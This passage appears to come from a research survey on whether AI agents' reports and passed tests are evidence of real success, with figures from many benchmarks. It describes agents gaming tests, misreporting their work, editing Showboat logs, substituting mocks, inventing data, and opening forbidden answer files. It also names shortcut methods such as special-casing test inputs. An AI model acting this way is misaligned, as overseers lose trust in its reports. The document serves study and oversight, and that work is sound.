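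The value of a "done" also depends on the model that produced it. False successes made up 13% of the failures of GPT-5.2 and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. A "done" would raise the probability of success from the same 78% to 96% for GPT-5.2 but only to 82% for the Qwen model. Advani read the Qwen model's reasoning and found arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

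Independent checking may explain why agents' reports were more honest in telecom than in the other domains, but Advani offers this only as a hypothesis. In airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act and can check the outcome, so it might immediately object to a false claim. However, telecom was the only domain of this kind, it had just 15 false successes, and its tasks also differed from the others in other ways. For instance, agents in telecom may have had more occasion to hand a difficult customer over to human staff, which counts as an honest failure. The wording rules are a less likely explanation, since ambiguous messages were about as common in telecom as in airline.

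A better test would run the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can check the outcome and once with one who cannot.

### Reports that rest on false evidence

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used paired runs of this sort to study how agents cope with obstacles on websites. The researchers built 519 pairs of browser tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same instruction and standard of success, but one version of the website contained an obstacle, such as a temporary server error, a decoy record or a false message that the site had saved a change. Every obstacle left some sign of the true state, and a competent user could get around it.

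In one task, the agent had to return an item to a shop. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted the return and received a forged network response indicating success. It declared the run finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status, but the shop had recorded no return. The same model completed the task on the unmodified website.

This looks like sincere error. The agent based its claim on a success message, which is usually reliable evidence, and anyone reading its transcript would have seen the same message. Checking the order status again would prevent such a mistake, but training the agent to report honestly what it observed would not. Across the six agents that read the text of web pages, 70% of runs with a forged success response failed, with rates between 62% and 94% depending on the model.

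People handled the obstacles better than the agents did. On a subset of 140 tasks, obstacles of all kinds lowered human participants' first-attempt pass rate by 10 points, from 76% to 66%. The six agents lost 23 points on average over the full set. The obstacles also made the participants use more clicks and take slightly more time.

Of the runs with an obstacle that these agents declared finished, between 54% and 85% had failed, depending on the agent. Yin and colleagues chose the obstacles to cause trouble, so this range can't be used to estimate failure rates on ordinary websites, but it can be used to compare agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 44.5% of the runs with obstacles and declared nearly all of them finished, so its declaration raised the probability of success only from 44.5% to 46%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 32% but declared only about 65% of its runs finished, so its declaration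 raised the probability from about 32% to 45%. Opus's declaration was therefore stronger evidence of success, even though the two agents' declarations were right about equally often.

### Admissions of failure

An agent that declares a run finished may be claiming success or admitting failure. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of final report. Their benchmark gives a coding agent a written requirement to build, extend or improve another AI agent, then runs that second agent on cases the coding agent never saw. They checked the final reports against the coding agent's transcript, the files it delivered and the feedback it received during the run.

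The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on building a new agent and 3 of 19 reports on improving an existing one. All nine claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. A sample of 61 reports may have missed some false admissions, but this pattern is what one would expect if agents learn mainly to produce reports that sound finished, since they have little to gain by inventing a failure.

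An overseer can therefore give more weight to an admission than to a claim of completion, but should not treat every run without a "done" as a failure. The retail calculation assumes that every successful run ends in "done", so any other ending proves failure. If one successful run in ten ended without a claim of success, the runs without a "done" would include about 313 successes and 474 failures, so 40% of them would be successful. Yang and colleagues warn that scoring agents only on the absence of false claims would favour omission. An agent could then score well by hedging everything, and its admissions would lose their value as evidence.

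The count of nine contradicted reports also understates how far the work fell short. The newly built agents scored an average of 11 out of 100 on the unseen cases, yet most of the reports about them did not conflict with the records. This is partly because the benchmark ran those cases only after the coding agent had stopped, so the coding agent's records couldn't include the results.

In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an extended version of an existing agent, the delivered agent itself reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. One agent, which was supposed to update documentation, left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every test case but declared its run complete.

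### Whether another model can catch a false report

Companies often have a second language model read an agent's transcript and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used AUROC to measure how well each separated false successes from real ones. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. The best combination of judge and instructions scored 0.64, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

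Advani attributes this to the agents' confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges gave runs with confident wording failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs with admissions of failure, whether or not the run had actually failed. The AgentSWE results suggest that it is reasonable to take an admission of failure seriously. But false and true reports of success end in the same confident wording, so a judge that relies on that wording to check a report cannot tell them apart.

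But the closing message can't be the whole explanation. When Advani removed it, the best judge's score rose only from 0.58 to 0.64. The five judges still scored between 0.48 and 0.61 when they saw only customer requests and tool outputs, with all of the agent's prose removed. Giving them the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, didn't help either. On AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, the judges saw no prose, only the list of calls the agent had made to the apps. Advani found that they took long lists as a sign of success even when the agent had only read data.

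Advani got better results with a much simpler program, a classifier trained on the frequencies of words and word pairs in runs with known outcomes. It scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. An overseer who could review only the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. Half of the classifier's warnings would be false alarms. The classifier also depended on the vocabulary of each domain. When it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the other way round, it scored at most 0.70. An agent could probably learn to avoid the telltale words, since rewriting honest failures in a confident style changed the verdict in 20% to 25% of cases.

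Yang and colleagues got far better results from a language model. Their FaithDetector has OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pick out each checkable claim in a report, compare it with the transcript and return a verdict with the supporting evidence. The instructions draw on the kinds of error found in the study. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

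| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims caught | 87% | 60% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |
| Unfaithful claims missed, of about 480 | about 60 | about 195 |
| False alarms | about 40 | about 80 |

(The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages.) One report described a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, while the answer to the simple question was that nothing was clearly wrong. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a report that installing some packages had created a file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The file had not existed before, the installation had succeeded, and installing those packages normally creates it.

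These results are compatible with Advani's. GPT-6 Astra is a much newer model than any of Advani's judges, and FaithDetector examines claims one at a time instead of giving a verdict on a whole run. The standards of truth also differed. Advani's judges had to predict the result of the benchmark's final-state check, while Yang and colleagues labeled claims as unfaithful by reading the same records as the detector. They acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with it. If an agent reported success after a forged confirmation, the annotators and the detector might both find the claim well supported.

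### Agreement without independence

*My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything*, by a developer who had built a tool for running coding agents, describes an agent that reported success on a feature it had not written. The first run did much of the work but reached its turn limit. Under the tool's instructions, agents could not commit code, meaning save it permanently to the project's history, until the tests passed. The agent had committed nothing because it had not yet written any tests. When the developer resumed the task, the new run started with no code changes and a to-do list with nearly every item ticked off. It put off one item, ticked the last one and finished after seven turns. A code review then found no changes to review.

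Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that three clues had agreed: the to-do list implied that the earlier steps were complete, the clean workspace implied that no unfinished edits remained, and the resumed conversation described progress. All three came from the same failed attempt, so their agreement added nothing. An overseer may multiply the likelihood ratios of several clues only if the clues are independent of one another both when the claim is true and when it is false. Three such clues, each with a ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 27. If the second and third merely repeat the first, the combined ratio remains 3.

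The developer changed the tool so that a failing run saves its partial work and a resumed run checks the to-do list against the code before continuing. This check would have exposed the problem, because the state of the code does not depend on the list.

The same difficulty arises when an overseer asks several agents for their opinion. *Loop Engineering* warns that if a reviewing agent has the same premises and context as the agent that did the work, it may only restate that agent's conclusion, even if its instructions give it a different role. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents read a shared information feed and drew conclusions about a rumour. Acceptance of the rumour stayed above 50% both when the group decided by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed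 the answers.

Similar models also tend to fail on the same tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of agents that ran on the same model. One failed 39.4% of its missions and the other 37.2%. The published counts imply that both failed on about 36% of missions, compared with about 15% if their failures had been independent. In 90% of the missions where at least one failed, both did. In some set-ups the first agent handed its work to the second, so an early failure could cause a later one. But when agents worked in parallel on models from different companies, the odds of one failing were still at least 18 times higher if the other had failed.

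These are failures to do the work rather than false reports, but they limit how much a second agent's agreement can count as evidence. An agent that would have made the same mistake is less likely to recognise it. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) reaches a similar result for groups of agents that select relevant items from a collection. Comparing the agents with one another can reveal how their biases differ, but not a bias they all share. Detecting a shared bias requires a judgement from outside the group or an assumption about the agents.

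Studies of false reports also share some sources. Yang and colleagues took their conceded claims from episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as misreporting. Both studies describe agents that report partial progress as completion, but their agreement is closer to a second reading of the same evidence than to independent confirmation.

### What the logs leave out

Some claims cannot be checked against the records. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the 395 conceded claims they collected, because the records did not establish the state of the work. They also set aside 16 randomly sampled reports that they could not resolve. In the 435 reports they kept, they did not count a claim as unfaithful if it could not be checked. The true share of reports with an unfaithful claim could therefore be higher than 37%, since an agent may, for example, make a false statement about a remote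 server whose output does not appear in the transcript.

Logs of complaints have a larger gap, because they contain only the errors that someone noticed and mentioned. A developer who believes a false report leaves the same record as one who receives a true report. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all of the saved code grew from under 20% to over 50% within eight months. If developers in such sessions read less of the code, complaints could become rarer even though the reports were just as unreliable. This may partly explain why Tang and colleagues measured a fall in the overall rate of problems, although most of their data is from an earlier period.

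Some failed sessions may also be missing from SWE-chat, because its logging tool links each session to saved code and developers may abandon a hopeless session without saving anything. Baumann and colleagues calculate that their average success rating of 73 out of 100 would fall to 59 if a fifth of all sessions were abandoned and scored zero. The developers had all chosen to publish their logs, and their projects were public, so a company with private code and stricter release procedures might see a different error rate.

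A log often does not show why a report was wrong. Tang and colleagues used a language model to label the cause of each episode, but in nearly half of the misreporting episodes the conversation did not reveal one. A benchmark can show more when researchers make a controlled change. Yin and colleagues, for example, knew which success messages they had forged. Even then, the transcript may not show whether an agent missed the signs of trouble or noticed and ignored them.

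The sampled models are also getting old. In Tang and colleagues' SWE-chat data, the sessions ended in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude models wrote 95% of the responses whose model was recorded. Advani's tau2-bench runs used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The newest model in any of these studies, GPT-6 Astra, only detected other agents' errors, and nobody measured how often its own reports were wrong. The share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% to 79% among models of about the same age, so an overseer can't predict a new model's rate from the rates for older ones.

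## What a passed test shows in controlled experiments

The benchmarks in the previous section used a final-state check to test whether an agent's report was true. But a check can pass even when the work is unfinished. Experiments can show how this happens, because the researchers decide what the agent sees and can examine its work in detail afterwards.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. Users can sort and select the table's rows and resize its columns. The original works with the web framework React, and the agents had to reproduce its behaviour for another framework, Angular. The instructions required a reusable library that developers could build into their own programs and ruled out a one-off demo. Both agents were versions of GitHub's Copilot, one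 running on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5.

A library has no page of its own to click on, so the researchers' 222 tests open a demo page in a browser and operate the table there. The page is supposed to import the library and display its table. The original passes all the tests, so a faithful copy would too.

Each agent attempted the task nine times. In three runs it had no access to the tests. In three others it could run them as often as it liked but saw only their names and results, and it was told to use them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the last three it also had access to the tests but was not given this instruction.

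| Access to the tests | Scores on Claude Opus 4.7 | Scores on GPT-5.5 | Runs in which the demo page did some of the library's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | Not applicable |
| Yes, with the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | Claude 0 of 3, GPT 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | Claude 2 of 3, GPT 3 of 3 |

Without access, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. They checked their work with unit tests, which run small pieces of code in isolation and so could not show how the table responded to a user. One agent considered testing in a browser, decided its unit tests were enough, and missed 33 behaviours. With access, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The agent in the other run never ran the tests, and its library scored 161.

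The near-perfect scores did not show that the libraries worked. Ma and colleagues read the delivered code for four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard. In 7 of the 12 runs with access, the demo page used its own code for at least one of these functions, either because the library had no version of it or because the page never called the complete version there. One agent put everything into a single 1,758-line file and created no library, but its final report listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" among the things it had built.

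Take the claim that the library performs all four functions. Among the runs with access, the claim was true of five, four of which scored 221 or 222. It was false of seven, all of which scored 221 or 222. The likelihood ratio of a near-perfect score is therefore

$$\frac{4/5}{7/7} = 0.8.$$

Twelve runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the score clearly did not distinguish good libraries from bad ones. But it is excellent evidence that the demo page behaves like the original table. An overseer who needed one web page would have been right to accept the work, while one who needed a component for ten other pages would have received nothing usable for some functions.

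The experiment is less conclusive about whether access to the tests caused the problem. The agents with access also received a copy of the original's demo pages. The libraries from the runs without access had no page the tests could use, so Ma and colleagues wrote one for each and connected it to the library themselves. Those agents therefore could not have moved the library's work into the page that the researchers tested. Still, the agents with access neglected other things that the tests didn't cover. All three Claude runs without access included at least ten test files of the agent's own and a manifest for publishing the library, while none of the six with access included either.

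### Disabling the part that should matter

Reading code is slow and a reader can get it wrong, so Ma and colleagues confirmed their findings by ablation, which means disabling one part of a system to find out what depends on it. Two of the runs make a good comparison. Both passed all 222 tests, including 29 tests of column resizing. From reading the code, the researchers believed that the demo page used the library's resizing function in the Claude run but not in the GPT run. They then did the following in each run:

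1. They found the function in the library that stores a column's new width.
2. They replaced its contents with an instruction to do nothing, but kept its name and inputs so that the rest of the program still ran.
3. They reran the 29 resize tests on the agent's own demo page.

In the Claude run, 12 of the 29 tests now failed, but in the GPT run all 29 still passed because the page resized its columns with its own code. Ma and colleagues repeated the procedure for all 12 library functions that appeared to be unused, and no test result changed. They also disabled keyboard navigation in two libraries where it appeared to be in use, and passes fell from 34 to 19 in one and from 34 to 27 in the other.

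An overseer can test other demonstrations the same way, by breaking the thing that the claim is about and seeing whether the result changes. This measures how often the test would pass if the claim were false, which the overseer usually has to guess when estimating a likelihood ratio. After the edit, the library certainly cannot resize columns, so if the tests still pass, their passing was never evidence that it could. The health check that passed while the old version of the service was still running was an accidental example of this.

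An overseer can also use ablation to judge individual tests. In the Claude run, 17 resize tests passed even with the function disabled, presumably because they check other things, such as whether the resize handle appears. An overseer with only those 17 tests would have learned nothing about whether a user could change a column's width.

A useful test can still give an unchanged result if the person making the edit changed a copy of the code that the program does not load, or if a backup took over. So it helps to have a case where the result does change, as it did in the Claude run. A changed result shows that the test depends on the code, but not that the code is right. Disabling a sorting function that puts dates in the wrong order would also cause more tests to fail. Mutation testing, an older technique in software engineering, partly addresses this problem by making many small changes,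 such as swapping "greater than" for "less than", and counting how many the tests catch.

A controlled experiment may need to remove something the agent added. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to get existing software running when a component it relied on was missing. In some cases the tests passed only because the agent had written a replacement for the component. Telling agents not to do this made it less common but did not prevent it. An overseer who deleted the replacement and reran the tests would see that the pass had depended on it.

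### Tests that check nothing

Agents often write the tests as well as the program. A useful test runs some code and compares the result with what it should be, which programmers call an assertion. Suppose a test runs a program to calculate the 20% tax on €100 but has no assertion. The test passes whether the answer is 20, 2,000 or minus 5. The pass is evidence that the program does not crash, but if the program runs, the pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that its answer is right. Ablation exposes such a test, because the test still passes when the tax function always returns zero.

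Such tests are easy to find in published code. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined the changes that five coding agents made to test files in 33,596 pull requests on GitHub. They combined all of an agent's additions to one file in one pull request into a single patch, then used a program to search the resulting 86,156 patches for assertions. 80.2% of the patches had no assertions or only weak ones, such as a check that a result exists.

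That figure makes agents' tests look worse than they are. Many patches changed a file that already had assertions, so a patch that only renamed a variable would count as having none. New test files are a fairer basis for comparison, and the share of them with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The "weak" group also included tests that check only whether some condition is true, which can be demanding if the condition is specific. The agents were active between December 2024 and July 2025, so newer ones may do better.

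A strong assertion can still be wrong. If an agent runs a faulty program and copies its output into the test as the expected answer, the test will pass because of the fault and will fail if someone fixes the program. Banik and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which language models often wrote assertions that matched what a program did instead of what it should do. Their own search could detect whether a test compared two values, but not whether the expected value was correct.

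### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Ablation requires someone to take each piece of work apart, but in *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found a way to detect reward hacking from the test result alone. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what its designers wanted it to capture. They took existing programming tasks and changed a test to contradict the written specification, so a program could pass only by violating the specification. One task was to count the numbers in a range that met certain conditions. The right answer for one range was 2, but the altered test required 3. Another version of the benchmark kept the correct test and added a contradictory one.

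In the main experiments, the agent had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that followed them would fail, so a pass proved that the agent had departed from the specification, the opposite of what a pass normally suggests.

This reasoning holds only if the altered test rejects correct work. For SWE-bench tasks, which come from real software projects, Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct repair and an empty one against the altered tests, and removed any task in which either passed. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming puzzles, because it has no standard solutions.

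OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong expected value, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench puzzles with the same kind of change. Some of the agents that passed edited the tests. Others left the tests alone and wrote programs that recognised the test's input, returned different outputs for the same input, or changed what counted as equal. An overseer who checked the test files for changes would have caught only the edits.

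Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strict ones. On the corresponding SWE-bench tasks, a similar change reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%.
- Letting the agent end the task by flagging it for a person reduced GPT-5's rate on those SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.
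- Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, since an agent that cannot see the wrong answer has no reason to produce it. But agents also solved fewer of the ordinary, unaltered tasks.
- Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored their performance on ordinary tasks and blocked one method of cheating, but not the others.

A pass on an impossible task does not prove that the agent intended to deceive. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, point out that an agent faced with inconsistent tests may repair them and say so. Such an agent breaks the rule against editing tests but reports honestly, and an overseer who read its report would know not to rely on the pass.

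### Shortcuts beside an honest route

In most later benchmarks, the agent can complete the task honestly, and researchers measure how often it takes a shortcut anyway. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines. In one task, an agent had to train a small statistical model and report its accuracy. It discovered that the checking program never loaded the model, so it invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. The visible check accepted this staged demonstration, but Thaman detected it by recalculating the result on hidden data.

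The models took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data or tighter limits but the same shortcuts available, and every model's rate rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and OpenAI's o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. The smallest increases could be due to chance, but chance would not explain increases in all 13 models. An agent's record of avoiding shortcuts on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that it will avoid them on hard ones, where an overseer is also less able to judge the work by looking at it.

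Changing the environment had a larger effect. Thaman protected the scoring files, removed stray information, made the checks stricter and required proof of each step. The average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that agents completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

Phan and colleagues found much higher rates in September 2026, with newer models and more tempting shortcuts. In one of their tasks, an agent must work out where a photograph was taken by looking at it, but the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the clue does not count as cheating, but trying to read the file does. The benchmark has ten categories, five of which appear here with the results for four of the nine agents, in per cent:

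| Agent | Mathematical research | Simple computation | Knowledge work | Board games | Software engineering | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 43 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 100 | 55 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have nearly the same average, but an overseer would choose one for simple computation and the other for knowledge work. Even Opus 5.5, which had by far the lowest average, usually opened a planted proof when asked to prove a conjecture independently.

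One transcript also bears on how far to trust an agent's account of itself. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its abilities. After the checker rejected seven designs, the model searched for a colleague's submission. It wrote that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its own abilities and that it should not look, but its next command opened the file.

Reading a leaked answer undermines a test of an agent's ability more than a test of its output. If an agent copies the correct coordinates of a photograph, a check is good evidence that the answer is right, but no evidence that the agent can locate photographs. That matters to an overseer if the next photograph has no coordinates nearby.

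Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured how often AI agents opened leaked answers, without relying on a human or AI judge. They added a folder containing the official solution and tests to each of 89 tasks, and a monitoring program recorded whether the agent opened the files. With no warning, five models opened them in 23% to 48% of runs. A general instruction to avoid unintended shortcuts roughly halved the rate for four models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 48% to 60%. When the instructions named the folder and told agents not to read it, three models never opened the files, but Gemini still did in 16% of runs.

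The monitoring program could not distinguish concealment from disclosure. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, which included a full solution, and wrote in its final report that it had used them to match the required behaviour. It offered to redo the task without the file. The run counts as a hack, and the passed test does not show whether Opus could have solved the task alone, but Opus disclosed this to the overseer in its report.

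### Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones

Some shortcuts produce work that does not function. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict values in tables of data and get the best score on a public test set. In one task, many records shared a source, such as a device, and each source had its own constant offset. Since the same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, an agent could look up each offset instead of predicting from the other measurements. This method scored excellently on the public test but failed on hidden data from new sources.

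Across seven agents, AI judges classed 57.1% of the results as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared sources and 16.3% on a task where the labels were random and there was nothing to learn. Rates by model ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low figure is misleading because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did, its rate was 46.8%. An explicit warning against relying on such shortcuts reduced the overall rate by only about six points.

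Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used hidden tests on much larger programs, including databases and an operating system. The agent could see tests of individual features. For a database, these might cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. The hidden tests used the same features together, as the specification required. The measure was the difference between the two pass rates,

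$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps were large. Claude Code's gaps averaged between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its attempts. The gap that only a tenth of runs exceeded grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. In an extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests.

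Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which goes too far, because an agent that tried to build a working database but made mistakes in how the features fit together would produce the same gap. The gap was larger for weaker models, as one would expect from ordinary lack of skill. Whatever the cause, if agents pass the visible tests whether or not the program works, a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

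A study of hacking exercises, *Every Model Cheats* (2026), gives enough figures to calculate the ratio for a whole set of tasks. The researchers gave 22 models 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks, which makes 506 attempts. The models passed 210, but 78 of those passes involved cheating, which leaves 132 clean solutions. If the cheated passes count as unsolved, a pass was certain for a solved task and had a probability of 78/374, or 21%, for an unsolved one. The likelihood ratio is

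$$\frac{1}{78/374} \approx 4.8,$$

which raises the probability that the model solved the task from 26% to 63%. Without the cheating, a pass would have settled the matter.

### From planted shortcuts to ordinary work

Experiments like these are good for identifying causes. Zhong and colleagues kept the model and the puzzles the same and changed only the instructions, so the fall from 92% to 1% must have come from the instructions. Phan and colleagues did something similar with a chess task whose earlier prompt had asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. They changed one sentence to ask instead for a demonstration of chess ability against other players, and cheating fell sharply.

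Thaman found that DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base model using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

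The rates themselves cannot be carried over to ordinary work. How often an agent games a test depends on how often it meets a shortcut and how often it then takes one:

$$P(\text{hack}) = P(\text{shortcut}) \times P(\text{hack} \mid \text{shortcut}).$$

A benchmark with a shortcut in every task measures only how often an agent takes a shortcut when one is available. If an agent takes 40% of the shortcuts it meets, but only one ordinary task in 50 offers one, it will game 0.8% of its ordinary tasks. Nobody has a good estimate of how many ordinary tasks offer a shortcut, and the number surely differs between a company that protects its tests and one that lets agents edit everything.

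The last term also depends on the kind of shortcut. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four of the models they had tested on two other benchmarks. The models gamed between 78% and 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, but at most 2% on EvilGenie, another set of programming problems. The model that most often opened the forbidden folder had the lowest rate on ImpossibleBench. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on text games. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of its sessions but looked up a hidden solution in only 10%, while Grok 4.1 Fast read the instructions in 26% and looked up the solution in 56%.

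Benchmarks that were not built to catch cheating can give much lower figures than the 37% of passes in the cybersecurity exercises. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), 14 models made 2,912 attempts at engineering tasks, and the researchers scored any attempt zero if deliberate cheating had affected the graded work. This changed only eight scores, or about 0.3% of the total. Other attempts that involved cheating had already scored zero, and the researchers may have missed other cases.

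Other records from runs without planted shortcuts are less reassuring. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 existing runs of agents doing open-ended research, such as improving a chip design or training a language model faster. Only 16% to 29% of the improvements that agents claimed were real when checked against the logged results. Because the researchers did not control the conditions, they could not tell how many of the false claims came from gaming the measure and how many from misreading noisy results.

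Experimental rates can also be too low. Agents in most benchmarks start each task with no memory of earlier work, whereas deployed agents may keep notes between sessions. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reran ImpossibleBench with models that remembered earlier, harmless sessions. The share of sessions in which the model edited the tests rose from 21% to 68% for Claude Opus 4.8, but only from 11% to 14% for Claude Fable 5.

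## Reported cases of staged and altered demonstrations

Most of the experiments in the previous section tempted agents on purpose, but misleading demonstrations have also occurred when nobody was trying to provoke them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a public catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. The catalogue excludes tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, and by June 2026 it contained 44 cases. In one, an agent built a mock web application and submitted a screenshot of it as proof of work on the real one.

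That agent showed the wrong thing on camera. Other reported cases involved a false record, a disabled test or a choice of which results to show.

| Method | What changes | What can still be genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting the object | The thing on display | The test and the record of it |
| Editing the record | The account of what happened | The program and the test |
| Changing the test | What a pass requires | The log of the pass |
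| Selecting favourable results | Which results the overseer sees | Every result on display |

Editing the record and changing the test are forms of tampering. Substitution and selection don't alter the tests or logs, so an overseer who checks only for tampering will miss them.

### Substituting the object

The agent in METR's catalogue claimed to have done its work on the real application, but its screenshot, though unaltered, showed a working page from a mock. Programmers often use mocks for testing, and this one would have been fine if the agent had disclosed it. The screenshot provided almost no evidence about the real application, since an agent that can build a convincing mock can produce the same image whether or not the real work is finished. The agent's transcript shows the substitution, because an agent has to write a mock before it can take a screenshot of it. METR found no incident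 in which an agent effectively erased such traces.

An agent can also substitute one action for another. CAISI, a centre at the US standards agency NIST, runs cybersecurity tests in which an agent must break into a server by exploiting a specific known flaw. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-4o had to send a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. It instead sent random data until the server was overwhelmed, which would work on many servers without the flaw. The scoring program counted this as a success because it checked whether the server had stopped responding. Hamin and Edelman found the command in 2025 when they searched CAISI's old transcripts for cheating. At least 4.8% of the logs from this set of tasks contained a success of this kind.

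Research agents have substituted data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that plan a machine-learning study, run it and write the paper. The task was to predict whether a sequence of coloured shapes satisfied a hidden rule. The researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data, so a perfect method would score only 80% or 70%. They ran each system 20 times.

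The resulting papers reported a method's accuracy as 100% in three runs of The AI Scientist v2 and 97.48% in a fourth, far above the maximum that the supplied data allowed. Luo and colleagues traced these scores to the system's tendency to use a small part of the data or generate a new dataset, which some of the papers did not mention. All five runs that exceeded the maximum had done one or the other.

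Agent Laboratory beat the ceiling only once, with 71% where the limit was 70%. The code showed that it had used a subset of the data. If the subset had 1,000 examples, the share of reversed answers would vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 percentage points, so a score of 71% would be unremarkable. In another run Agent Laboratory invented a dataset and scored 66%, which looked perfectly plausible. An impossible score proves that something is wrong, but a possible one is weak evidence that nothing is.

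Shah presented these findings at a conference on research integrity in May 2026, and the press coverage was harsher than the paper. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. Library Learning Space carried a report that they had made up data. "Made up data" is fair, since the systems generated datasets without disclosing it, which misleads readers of their papers whatever the reason. But the published experiments do not document agents reporting results without running an experiment, and the reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs for inventing data was an ordinary one, to speed up training or prototyping.

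### Editing the record

Simon Willison, a software developer, wanted coding agents to show him their work with fewer chances to cheat. In *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built* (2026), he describes Showboat, a small tool for this purpose. An agent gives Showboat a command, and Showboat runs it and writes both the command and its real output into a document. The agent can add notes and screenshots between the commands. The document is meant to read like a colleague's walk through a new feature.

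An agent that hands over such a document claims that the feature works and shows commands with outputs that fit the claim. But the document is an ordinary text file, and Willison has seen agents edit it directly instead of going through Showboat, so an output may not have come from the command above it. He does not describe how he caught them. A transcript would show the edit. Another way to check is Showboat's "verify" command, which, according to pkg.go.dev's *showboat*, reruns every command and compares the new outputs with the ones in the document.

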